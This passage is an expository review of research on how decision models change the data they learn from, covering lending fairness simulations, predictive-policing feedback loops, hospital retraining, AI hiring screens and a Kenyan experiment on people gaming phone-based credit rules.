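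A fairness rule can push the lender past that point. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of every group. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members, of whom 30 have an 85 percent chance of repaying, 30 have a 60 percent chance and 40 have a 40 percent chance.

| Share of the group approved | Who receives loans | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
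| 30% | The 30 safest applicants | +12.4 |
| 60% | Also the 30 with a 60% chance | +7.9 |
| 80% | Also 20 of those with a 40% chance | −4.1 |

A lender that considers only profit approves 30 percent of the disadvantaged group. If it approves 60 percent of the other group and must match that rate in the disadvantaged group, the disadvantaged group's average score still rises, but less than it would have without the rule. If the rate is 80 percent, the group's average score falls. The lender also loses money on the extra loans, but if the disadvantaged group is small, it loses less than it would by turning away profitable customers in the larger group.

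Liu and colleagues tested two fairness rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers as 18 percent of the population and white borrowers as the rest. The first rule, equal approval rates, lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan. It did not when a default cost ten times that profit, because the bank was then more cautious with everyone. The second rule, equality of opportunity, requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. It did not lower the Black group's average score in either case.

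The scores and repayment rates in this test are real, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions, as is the rule that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. If a refusal cost 20 points, the break-even chance would fall from 67 to 58 percent, and the borrower with a 60 percent chance would be better off with the loan. Liu and colleagues showed that fairness rules do harm in fewer cases if the bank has been underestimating how well the disadvantaged group repays. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending systems under many different settings, lists the penalty for default and the approval threshold among the factors that determine how strong the feedback is.

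Whether a fairness rule helps or harms can depend on how people are assumed to respond to decisions. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a 2020 conference paper that compared a "leg-up" effect of favourable decisions with a "lack of motivation" effect. Fairness rules helped only where the leg-up effect was stronger, and the researchers concluded that "the same fairness constraint can have opposite impact" in different settings.

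### From one round to many

Liu and colleagues stopped after one round, reasoning that over longer periods the wider economy might matter more than the lender's choices. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google extended the lending problem to many rounds. Borrowers in their simulation can come back for more loans, with a score that reflects how the earlier ones went.

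Equality of opportunity did worse over many rounds than it had in the one-round test. SwissCognitive's *Google's new ML fairness gym has a clear mission* (2020) reports that a lender following this rule sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-only lender would have, and lent that group too much. The gap in credit scores between the groups widened. The earlier result concerned one group's average score, not the gap between two groups, so the findings do not strictly contradict each other. But a regulator who had approved the rule on the one-round evidence would not have expected the gap to grow.

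The Google team also found that a lender can satisfy the rule every year and break it overall. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, explains this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears in the total. Suppose the lender approves 40 percent of the creditworthy applicants in both groups in the first year and 80 percent in the second. Group A has 100 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, and group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the lender approves 280 of 400 in group A (70 percent) but only 200 of 400 in group B (50 percent), a gap that an auditor checking each year separately would miss.

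Chen and colleagues used the same kind of credit-score data to study prediction error instead of fairness. They drew a sample with equal numbers from each demographic group. At each step they found the cut-off score that made the fewest errors on the current population, applied it, and changed each person's score according to the decision they received. The next step started from the changed population. The simulated lender retrained before every launch, which many real lenders don't do, but it still made more errors than it would have with the best cut-off for the population it was about to create.

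The gap stayed within the upper bound that Chen and colleagues had derived. It could not have been negative, because by definition no cut-off can do better than the best one, so the simulation shows only that the gap was not zero under their rule for updating scores. The size of the gap for a real lender would depend on how much its decisions change scores.

More recent work has mostly confirmed that treating groups equally when a decision is made does not make them equal later. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulated several lending cycles. A fairness constraint on the model narrowed the gap in approval rates, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved with or without it.

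### Applicants who stop applying

In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the pool of applicants is fixed. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) lets the lender's decisions affect who applies. Its simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with characteristics taken from an American income dataset, and the men start out wealthier. A borrower who repays becomes richer. Each approval temporarily encourages more applications from the same group, and a group also applies more when it is wealthier than average.

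The lender learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and adjusts them according to the reward they bring. Palit and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with one that takes the population's response into account. The results for the second learner, averaged over ten runs, include these:

| What the lender maximises | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap at the end | Men's wealth gain relative to women's |
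|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 times |

The penalty for unequal true positive rates made almost no difference. The lender soon satisfied the rule, so the penalty stopped affecting its decisions and it went back to maximising profit. Men submitted four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in a given period peaked at 5 to 7 percent and then declined, to 1.8 percent under this rule. The true positive rates stayed equal, but fewer and fewer women were counted in them.

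The penalty for unequal wealth cost the lender about a third of its profit, and it stayed in force because the wealth gap tended to reopen. Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar approach in 2018, in which a lender chooses its threshold by the effect on the disadvantaged group's scores, within a fixed limit on lost profit.

Palit and colleagues say their result confirms the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues described. The conclusion about equality of opportunity is similar, but the mechanism is nearly the opposite. In Liu and colleagues' 2018 model, default hurts the borrower and refusal does not, so the danger is too many loans. In Eutopia, a borrower who defaults ends up no poorer than before, so too much lending can hurt only the lender. Women fall behind because they receive too few loans. This difference helps explain a disagreement about lenders that only seek profit. Palit and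 colleagues found them about as harmful as lenders under equality of opportunity, but report that D'Amour and colleagues had found them harmless.

The result depends most on the rule that wealthier groups apply more. Palit and colleagues gave men and women the same response settings and attribute any difference that emerges to the lender's policy. Yet when the ordinary learner ended up approving nearly everyone, the wealth gap was over 3,000, far larger than under the profit-only lender in the table. The gap arose because men started out richer and so applied more often, and every loan made them richer still, not because the lender discriminated between applicants.

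The ordinary learner earned about 1.1 million and the other learner around 7 million, but this gap is not a reliable measure of what unawareness costs. Part of it may come from how well each algorithm learned, since approving nearly everyone would probably be a poor way to make money even if applicants never responded.

### Two police districts and one officer

A model can also go wrong when the population doesn't change and only the records do. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends police to places where they have recorded crime before. They modelled it as an urn in which each red ball stands for a recorded incident in district A and each black ball for one in district B. Every day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, he or she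 adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose that both districts have the same amount of crime, that a visit to either uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time, and that the old records happen to show 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. Over the next 100 days the officer makes about 60 visits to A and finds 6 crimes, and makes about 40 visits to B and finds 4. The records now show 66 and 44, which is still 60 percent in A. The new data repeat the imbalance in the old data, so collecting more of them never corrects the software's estimate that A has more crime.

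If the crime rates differ, the imbalance grows. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 20 percent of the time in A and 10 percent in B. Ensign and colleagues use the standard that patrols should be proportional to crime, so A should get two thirds of the visits. Both districts start with 10 recorded incidents, and the figures are averages.

| Block of 100 visits | Visits to A and B | Crimes found in A and B | Total records in A and B | Next share of visits to A |
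|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 10 and 5 | 20 and 15 | 57% |
| 2 | 57 and 43 | 11.4 and 4.3 | 31.4 and 19.3 | 62% |
| 3 | 62 and 38 | 12.4 and 3.8 | 43.8 and 23.1 | 65% |
| 4 | 65 and 35 | 13.1 and 3.5 | 56.9 and 26.5 | 68% |

The share passes the correct value of 67 percent in the fourth block and reaches 77 percent after ten blocks. District A's higher crime rate raises the share twice, once because there is more crime to find and again because more officers are there to find it.

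Ensign and colleagues proved that the district with more crime eventually receives all the visits, however small the difference in crime rates. Their example is a district with a rate of 10 percent and another with 11 percent. But if both start with 100 recorded incidents, it takes nearly three million visits on average before the 11 percent district has twice as many records as the other. Over any realistic period, chance and the old records would matter more than the runaway effect.

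The loop is faster with the larger numbers that Ensign and colleagues took from Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, estimated to have 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and removed 1 percent of the balls after each round because real software also discards old data. In proportion to these estimates, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days its share was approaching 100 percent.

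They then simulated the prediction model of PredPol, a commercial system, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. The results were less consistent, with the share of patrols varying widely from one run to the next and not settling at the correct level.

Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because residents can report a crime wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally in the example with rates of 20 and 10 percent, the share of visits to A settles at 73 percent, which is much better than 100 percent but still above two thirds. The calculation also assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting is uneven.

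Their remedy is to filter the software's training data without changing the software itself. The police leave out a larger share of the crimes discovered in a district when the officer visits it more often. In the fourth block of the table, 65 percent of visits go to A, so the police would keep about 35 percent of the 13.1 crimes found there, or 4.5. They would keep 65 percent of the 3.5 found in B, or 2.3. The ratio is then two to one, as it should be. With this filter, the simulated PredPol model fluctuated around the correct shares.

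The result depends entirely on the use of raw counts. A police force that divided the crimes it discovered in each district by the number of visits there would get the right rates, as long as it kept visiting both districts. The simulation also leaves out deterrence, so patrols never reduce crime. Finding out whether the loop operates in a working police force would require field trials and police records.

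### Outcomes that nobody sees, and outcomes that treatment changes

Lenders have the same blind spot as the officer, because they see repayment only from the people they approve. To check whether people who would repay have an equal chance of approval in both groups, a lender also needs to know how many of those it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) adds this blind spot to a simulated lending problem in which applicants have scores from 1 to 10. Learning methods designed to be fair then behaved like an ordinary method that maximizes only reward, and they failed to correct unfairness in the population as a whole. The paper proposes a method that, after careful tuning, was as fair as one with access to the hidden outcomes. That comparison is possible only in a simulation, where the researcher knows whether each refused applicant would have repaid.

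Hospitals usually see the outcome, but their treatment may have changed it. The radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues deployed a model only once, and retraining can make matters worse. Suppose 40 percent of a group of patients die without a treatment and 10 percent die with it. The hospital treats the group whenever its model forecasts a death rate of 20 percent or more, and the model has no data on who received treatment. If the hospital retrains the model each year on only the latest year's data, it alternates between treating and not treating the group, like the hospital in the readmission example of Perdomo and colleagues.

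A hospital might hope to avoid this by retraining on all its past records. Starting from one year without treatment, and with equal numbers of patients every year, the forecasts are then:

| Year | Forecast death rate | Does the hospital treat? | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | Yes | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 10% |
| 4 | 17.5% | No | 40% |
| 5 | 22% | Yes | 10% |
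| 6 | 20% | Yes | 10% |
| 7 | 18.6% | No | 40% |

From then on, the hospital withholds the treatment every third year. The forecast settles near 20 percent, which is the hospital's own threshold and not the death rate with or without treatment. In each untreated year, 30 more patients in every hundred die than would have with treatment. The example is invented and its patients are unrealistically uniform, but the problem clearly arises because the model pools treated and untreated patients. If the records showed who received treatment, even a simple model could learn both death rates, and the hospital would treat everyone in the group.

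### Hiring

Recent hiring simulations use real models and realistic applications, but they cover a single round. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tests whether language models that screen résumés prefer text they wrote themselves. In each run, the researchers took five candidates and gave each two résumés, one with a summary written by a person and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model then picked four of the ten résumés for interview. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average. The researchers ran this 30 times in each of 24 occupations with three models.

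The paper suggests that over repeated hiring cycles this preference could produce "lock-in", with the dominant model's style spreading through the applicant pool. It does not simulate those cycles, but a rough calculation can illustrate them. Suppose half of all applicants use the employer's preferred model to write their summaries, that these applicants are one and a half times as likely to get an interview, and that new applicants copy the two styles in proportion to their success. The share using the model then rises from 50 to 60 percent after one cycle, 69 after two and 77 after three, although no applicant has become a better worker. The speed depends on how well applicants can tell why others succeeded, which real applicants seldom find out.

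*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines what happens to people when many employers use models from the same supplier, in this case the assessment company pymetrics. The researchers had the company evaluate 1,000 randomly chosen real applicants with all 495 of its applicable models, to see whether people rejected by every employer they had applied to could have succeeded elsewhere. None of the applicants failed all 495. The share rejected by every model first fell below 0.1 percent with 25 models.

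The researchers ran the actual models in this simulation, so it needs no assumption about how the models work, but it does need one about how people behave. The sampled applicants had applied to jobs covered by an average of 1.23 models, far fewer than 25, and the paper notes that people are less likely to apply for work that is far away or in a different sector. A rejected applicant could almost always have found a model that would accept them, but few would have applied widely enough to reach it.

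## Experiments: do people change their behaviour when a model judges them?

Experiments test how real people respond to decision rules, whereas simulated applicants respond as researchers programmed them to. Researchers assign participants at random to different rules, or to no rule at all. An outside event such as a recession then affects every group alike, so any systematic difference between the groups comes from the rules. Researchers can therefore separate model-caused shift from outside shift, which a lender can't do with its ordinary records. But researchers can rarely put much money or anyone's career at risk, and most of these experiments last only days or weeks.

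### A lending app that made no loans

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that set credit limits according to how people use their phones. By one 2018 estimate, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment with an app that imitated these lenders. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who agreed to let the app record their calls, texts, battery levels and other phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid participants each week instead.

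Participants also answered a survey about their income and other characteristics and took a reasoning test, so the researchers could check how well phone use predicted these results. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and in test scores.

In some weeks the payment did not depend on phone use, which showed how people normally behaved. In other weeks the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour. It might pay 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use resembled that of a particular type of person, such as a high earner or someone who did well on the reasoning test.

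### The cost of changing a habit

The researchers used the weeks with a single reward to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. They assumed that each further change is harder than the last, so that changing a behaviour by k actions a week costs a person ½ck². With a reward of β per action, the person gains

$$\beta k - \tfrac{1}{2}ck^2$$

which is highest when k = β/c. If a reward of one cent per text leads people to send 25 more texts a week, then c is 1/25, or 0.04. The final estimates include these, where the last column is simply 1/c:

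| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Predicted weekly change for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | almost none |

The order makes sense, since texts are easy to send and it is hard to make other people call. The individual figures are much less certain. In a direct comparison, each cent of reward raised the number of texts sent by 24.5, with a standard error of 16, so the data for that behaviour alone are compatible with no response. Taken together, the rewarded behaviours clearly changed (p < 0.001), and the changes were roughly proportional to the rewards, as the formula requires, although people seemed to respond less to penalties.

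People differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-described technical skill explained little of the difference.

Opinions were a poor substitute for the experiment, though they would have been cheaper to collect. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online workers with a few experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The researchers' measurements of how hard each behaviour was to change had a correlation of only 0.30 with the difficulty implied by these guesses. The respondents generally thought the behaviours were easier to change than they were.

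### A rule that allows for the response

If everyone responded equally, a lender could correct for it by subtracting the average response, but unequal responses are harder to correct. Suppose the right payment for each person is $1 for every call they normally make in a week, and the normal number of calls has a standard deviation of 2. A rule trained on old records pays $1 per call and makes no errors on those records. After launch, half the people can't change their habits, while the other half make 4 extra calls each and are overpaid by $4. The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) rises from zero to $2.83. If the lender then pays everyone $2 less, it overpays half of them by $2 and underpays the rest by $2, so the error is still $2.

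Paying 60 cents per call plus a suitable fixed amount works better. People who can respond then make only 2.4 extra calls, which earn them $1.44, and the error is $1.08. This rule also has an error of $1.08 on the old records, where the ordinary rule has none, so anyone who compared the two on old records would choose the wrong rule.

Björkegren and colleagues' strategy-robust rule makes this calculation for several behaviours at once. Ordinary training chooses the fixed amount α and the weight β that minimise the average of (y − α − βx)², where y is the right payment and x the person's normal behaviour. Robust training replaces x with the behaviour that the rule itself will produce:

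$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \alpha - \beta\,(x + \beta/c)\big)^2\Big]$$

The cost c varies from person to person, and the lender doesn't know anyone's individual cost, so it averages over the range of costs found in the experiment. The model usually gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change, because people also differ most in how much they change them.

The standard rule for income, for instance, subtracted 0.40 cents for every text sent, and added 0.07 cents for every text received and 0.63 cents for every call made. The robust rule subtracted only 0.11 cents for every text sent and ignored texts received. It instead subtracted 0.12 cents for every text sent or received in the evening, which is somewhat harder to change. It added 0.54 cents for every call made, slightly less than the standard rule.

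In simulations based on the measured costs, leaving out the behaviours that are easiest to change made the rules harder to manipulate, but it also discarded useful information and performed worse than the robust method. Repeated retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then deteriorated. For the reasoning test, it eventually did worse than a rule that had never been retrained.

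### What happened when people saw the formula

In the final phase, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard or a robust rule. Some participants learned only what the app was meant to predict and how much they could earn. Others also saw the formula written in words and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different amounts of phone use.

The table gives the root mean squared error of the payments, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to predict.

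| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old records, nobody responding | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule did slightly worse than the standard rule on old records but 11 percent better once people knew the formula (p = 0.021). Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent and the robust rule's by 11 percent. An organisation that switched from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one would see its error rise by only 9.3 percent.

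These estimates have changed between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported increases of 23 percent and about 8 percent, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17 and 6 percent. The robust rule was well ahead in each version, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

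Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give two further reasons for caution in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They chose what to predict partly by looking for characteristics where the standard and robust rules differed, a criterion not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this tends to favour cases sensitive to manipulation. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was 5 percent and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

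They also repeated the comparison without people who had earlier received a reward for one of the same behaviours. The disclosed robust rule still did better, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the disclosed standard rule. But the hidden standard rule had an error of $5.12 in this group, so disclosing it appears not to have made it less accurate. The $5.12 figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45, but it suggests that the robust rule's advantage under disclosure is better established than the 23 percent loss in performance from disclosing a standard rule.

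### Presenting oneself to an algorithm

Unlike the Kenyan participants who saw a formula, job applicants usually know at most that an algorithm will assess them, and have to guess what it rewards. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found across twelve studies with 13,342 participants that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they know AI will assess them.

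In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI to assess them rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a person. They also believed more strongly that the assessor gave weight to analytical qualities.

Another study compared these self-descriptions with ones people gave when nobody was assessing them. The average self-rating for analytical approach was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor. So people raised their ratings for a human too, but by less than half as much as for an AI.

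In four larger studies, participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, instead of giving ratings. In the first, 1,789 people knew that their ranking would affect whether they were admitted to a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes can add up to between 10, if they take the top four places, and 26, if they take the bottom four. The median sum was 16 for people assessed by an algorithm and 18 for people assessed by a person. The gap in the other three studies was one or two points. The effects were small but appeared in all four studies.

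People appear to emphasise analytical attributes under AI assessment because they believe AI values them. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, those participants ranked analytical attributes even lower than people facing a human assessor did. Telling participants that an AI would do the first assessment and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect without eliminating it.

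To estimate how much this could change who gets selected, Goergen and colleagues had some participants answer the same questions twice, at least four days apart, once for an AI and once for a person. If an employer accepted everyone with an average analytical rating above 6, 27 percent of participants would get the job only when an AI assessed them. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

The assessor probably does not account for all of the 27 percent. People's answers to a questionnaire vary from one occasion to the next, so some would have crossed the cut-off even with the same assessor. The figure also depends on the cut-off being fixed. An employer with ten places would choose the ten people with the highest ratings, and would choose the same ten if everyone's rating rose by half a point. As with the Kenyan payments, the order changes only if some people adjust more than others. Younger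 people did adjust more in one study, but most of the personal characteristics that Goergen and colleagues examined, including knowledge of AI, made no clear difference.

Two studies involved real job seekers. In the first, 278 freelancers applied for an event-planning job. Those told to expect an AI assessor rated their own analytical approach at 4.41 on average, compared with 4.02 among those told to expect a human. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the hiring platform. The second study surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. Those who suspected that an algorithm was more involved also reported changing their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

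Most theory of performative prediction assumes that the shift in data depends on the model's parameters or predictions. In these experiments, people often had no particular model to respond to and changed their behaviour just because they were told about an "algorithm". An employer could therefore replace its screening model with a very different one and see no change in how applicants present themselves, or add a notice about AI to its website and see a large change. New York City, Illinois and the European Union now require such notices in some form.

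### Who stays in the applicant pool

A model can also change its data by discouraging people from applying. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested this on 3,296 people who had applied for real jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. All of them received an email saying they had passed the first stage, and their next step was randomly assigned.

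| Next step | Number invited | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview by video call | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview, with no interviewer present | 2,535 | 40% |

More than half of the people who would otherwise have continued dropped out when they had to record an interview. This requirement did not mainly deter weak candidates. Among applicants with a college degree, 87 percent confirmed their interest but only 41 percent completed a recorded interview. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one, but there was no such gap among people who only had to click a link.

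Recorded interviews are often a step in automated hiring. They put some people off, but evaluation by an AI did not seem to be the reason. In one experiment, half of those invited to a recorded interview learned that an AI would evaluate it, and half that the hiring team would. Completion was 3 percentage points lower in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). A separate experiment with 606 people suggested other reasons. Participants thought that an employer using recorded interviews would invite more candidates, which would increase competition, and they considered the process less fair.

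Avery and colleagues then had both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the completed interviews. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would have a new or more senior job a year later. The share of women on its shortlists was also over 10 percentage points higher. An employer that looked only at these results might not notice that 60 percent of those invited never got far enough for the tool to score them. This is the sampling loop described by Pagan and colleagues, except that the interview format causes most of the loss of applicants.

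Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, isolated the effect of the evaluator in an online experiment. Participants wrote an application, then chose between entering it in a competition for a high payoff and taking a safe alternative. Each person made this choice four times, once each for a human evaluator, ChatGPT, and two combinations of them. With ChatGPT alone, application rates were 4.6 percentage points lower among women and 3.2 points lower among men than with a human alone. Application rates were also lower with the combinations than with a human alone.

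These effects are close to the 3 points that Avery and colleagues found among real applicants, and the agreement makes a small deterrent effect more believable than either result would alone. Such an effect changes the mix of applicants only slightly in a direct way. For example, if there were equal numbers of men and women and 60 percent of each group would apply to a human evaluator, AI evaluation would lower women's share of applicants from 50 to 49.4 percent.

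Who drops out may matter more. Irlenbusch and colleagues had every application scored, including those participants chose not to enter. The AI scored women who disliked competition higher than any other group, yet they were the least likely to apply. An employer could not learn this from its own records, which contain no scores for people who don't apply.

Earlier research points in the other direction. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite field evidence from tech recruitment that the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants, largely because women expected less prejudice from an AI. Other experiments they review found that qualified women applied less when they knew an algorithm might be biased, and that this gap closed when they learned the algorithm could not see gender. The effect of AI screening on who applies seems to depend on what applicants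 have heard about it, so an employer can't safely assume even the direction of the change.

### Improvement or gaming

In the Kenyan experiment, sending fewer texts could not raise anyone's income. The researchers had fixed the right payment in advance, so any response to the formula was gaming. People can also respond by misreporting. Björkegren and colleagues cite a nationwide experiment in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, to look poorer.

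People can also respond to a credit score in more useful ways. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) ran a randomised trial with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers. Some received messages telling them they could view their FICO score, the most common credit score in the United States. Those borrowers made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose slightly. Lenders want the score to predict whether people will pay on time, so this was a real improvement, unlike the 100 points gained by the applicant who spent all their savings.

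The difference probably arises because one rule rewards a good payment history, which is hard to improve without paying, while the other rewards sending fewer texts, which anyone can do. Theorists disagree about whether people who change their profile then repay at the same rate as those who already had that profile. To settle the question, a lender would need to vary the scoring rule at random, lend to everyone on the same terms and compare repayment among people with equal scores.

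### Responding to the wrong rule

Theorists of strategic response usually assume that people know the rule and make the changes that benefit them most. The Kenyan participants came fairly close to this when they could see the formula on their screens. About 75 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the rewarded direction, although most were too small to distinguish from chance. When the formula was hidden, and participants knew what the app was meant to detect but not how, only 39 percent of the changes were in the rewarded direction.

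Even the informed participants responded less than the theory predicted. Björkegren and colleagues had calculated from the measured costs that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Their prediction for the robust rule was much closer ($4.02 against an actual $4.13). The method seems to work by avoiding rules that would be very easy to exploit, and may not need exact cost estimates.

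The disclosure was also unusually simple. Each formula used at most three behaviours, and the app offered "5 shillings for every 10 calls" instead of half a shilling per call because people in focus groups had struggled with decimals. Few real applicants could work out the best response to a model with hundreds of features, even if the lender published it.

In the hiring experiments, people acted on mistaken beliefs about their chances. In the competition run by Irlenbusch and colleagues, competitive men who applied to a human evaluator were less likely to succeed than competitive men who stayed out would have been. The women the AI would have scored highest underestimated themselves. A lender or employer that planned only for well-informed, strategic applicants would not anticipate these responses.

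### A few dollars for a few weeks

Participants in Kenya had less to gain than the advertised maximum of $10 suggests. Average payments in the disclosed condition were $3 to $4 a week, comparable to a typical Kenyan digital loan of about $5, but most of the payment for income was a fixed amount. A participant who made ten extra calls under the robust rule earned only about 5 cents more, and may have spent more than that on the calls. This may be why the results for income were so weak. Someone who needs a mortgage or a job has much more reason to change their behaviour.

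Participants also had little time to learn, because each challenge lasted about a week. The researchers also made sure that nobody who had seen a formula later faced a hidden rule for the same characteristic. Real borrowers can try repeatedly and tell each other what worked. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who studied a phone lender's approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. A hidden rule that is hard to game in its first week may therefore be much easier to game after a year.

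Other features of the experiments could exaggerate the response. The Kenyan app invited people to earn money by changing their behaviour, and reminded them every week. Irlenbusch and colleagues showed each participant all four types of evaluator, which draws attention to the differences between them. In most of the studies by Goergen and colleagues, people described themselves for a position they would never hold. Real applicants have to support their claims in later interviews, although they can now use AI tools to write their applications.

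None of these experiments followed a model through several rounds of retraining on the data it had changed, so they can't confirm or refute the convergence results or the long-run harms in the simulations. They measure how people first respond to a model, which the theorists had to assume. A lender could run a similar test before launch by offering randomly chosen customers a few cents to change individual features. It would learn roughly which features are easiest to change, but with such small rewards it would learn little about what people would do to get a loan they badly need.

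## Records from lending and hiring

Lenders and employers keep records of decisions made over many years, with far more at stake than the few dollars a week in the Kenyan experiment. But the decisions were not randomly assigned, and several things usually changed at the same time, so researchers have to work out afterwards which of them changed the data.

### Subprime mortgages, 1997 to 2006

American lenders securitised, or sold to investors, about 30 percent of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit histories. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines how this increase in securitisation affected the models that predicted defaults.

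Hard information is what a lender can document and pass on, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). Soft information can't be passed on this way. It might be a loan officer's sense that the borrower could soon lose a job, or that the appraiser has inflated the price of the house. Gathering soft information takes staff time. A lender that keeps its loans recovers this cost by avoiding bad borrowers, but a lender that sells them gets a price based only on the reported figures. Loans to a doubtful borrower and a sound one sell for the same price if those figures match, so the lender has no reason to gather soft information.

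Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and loan-to-value ratio. Ninety of them have a 5 percent chance of defaulting, ten have a 60 percent chance, and an interview would reveal who the ten are. If the lender interviews everyone and turns the ten away, 5 percent of its loans at that score default. If it stops interviewing and lends to all 100, 10.5 percent default. The default rate for people with these features has more than doubled, even though the applicants are the same.

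Interest rates are one way to check whether lenders stopped using soft information. A lender that uses information beyond the credit score will charge different rates to people with the same score. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with similar scores also narrowed, by about 7 percent a year for scores below 600 and 2.5 percent a year for higher ones. The faster narrowing at low scores fits the explanation that lenders stopped using soft information, because an interview adds the most information when the score is low.

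### A default model fitted on the early loans

Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. They used loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans. Like rating agencies' models, their model relied on hard information: the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and how much documentation the borrower had supplied.

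The model predicted too few defaults for loans from every year between 2001 and 2006, and the gap grew over that period. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, but the model predicted only about 6 percent. The gap was widest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios.

From 2003 it was also wider for loans with little documentation of income or assets, where a lender would have learned the most from an interview. Loans with full documentation went largely to the same neighbourhoods, so a local rise in unemployment should have affected both kinds.

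A placebo test checks whether a method finds an effect where there should be none. Rajan and colleagues ran one on low-documentation loans from years when lenders still sold relatively few of them. They fitted the model to loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults on those from 1999, then added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults on those from 2000. The average error was close to zero in both years, so the model could predict the next year's defaults as long as lenders kept screening as before.

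The fall in house prices, the obvious alternative explanation for the later failure, seems to have come too late to explain the model's errors on the earlier loans. The national house-price index did not drop below its level of two years before until August 2007. People who borrowed in 2004 or earlier therefore had two years of rising prices, yet the model still underpredicted their defaults.

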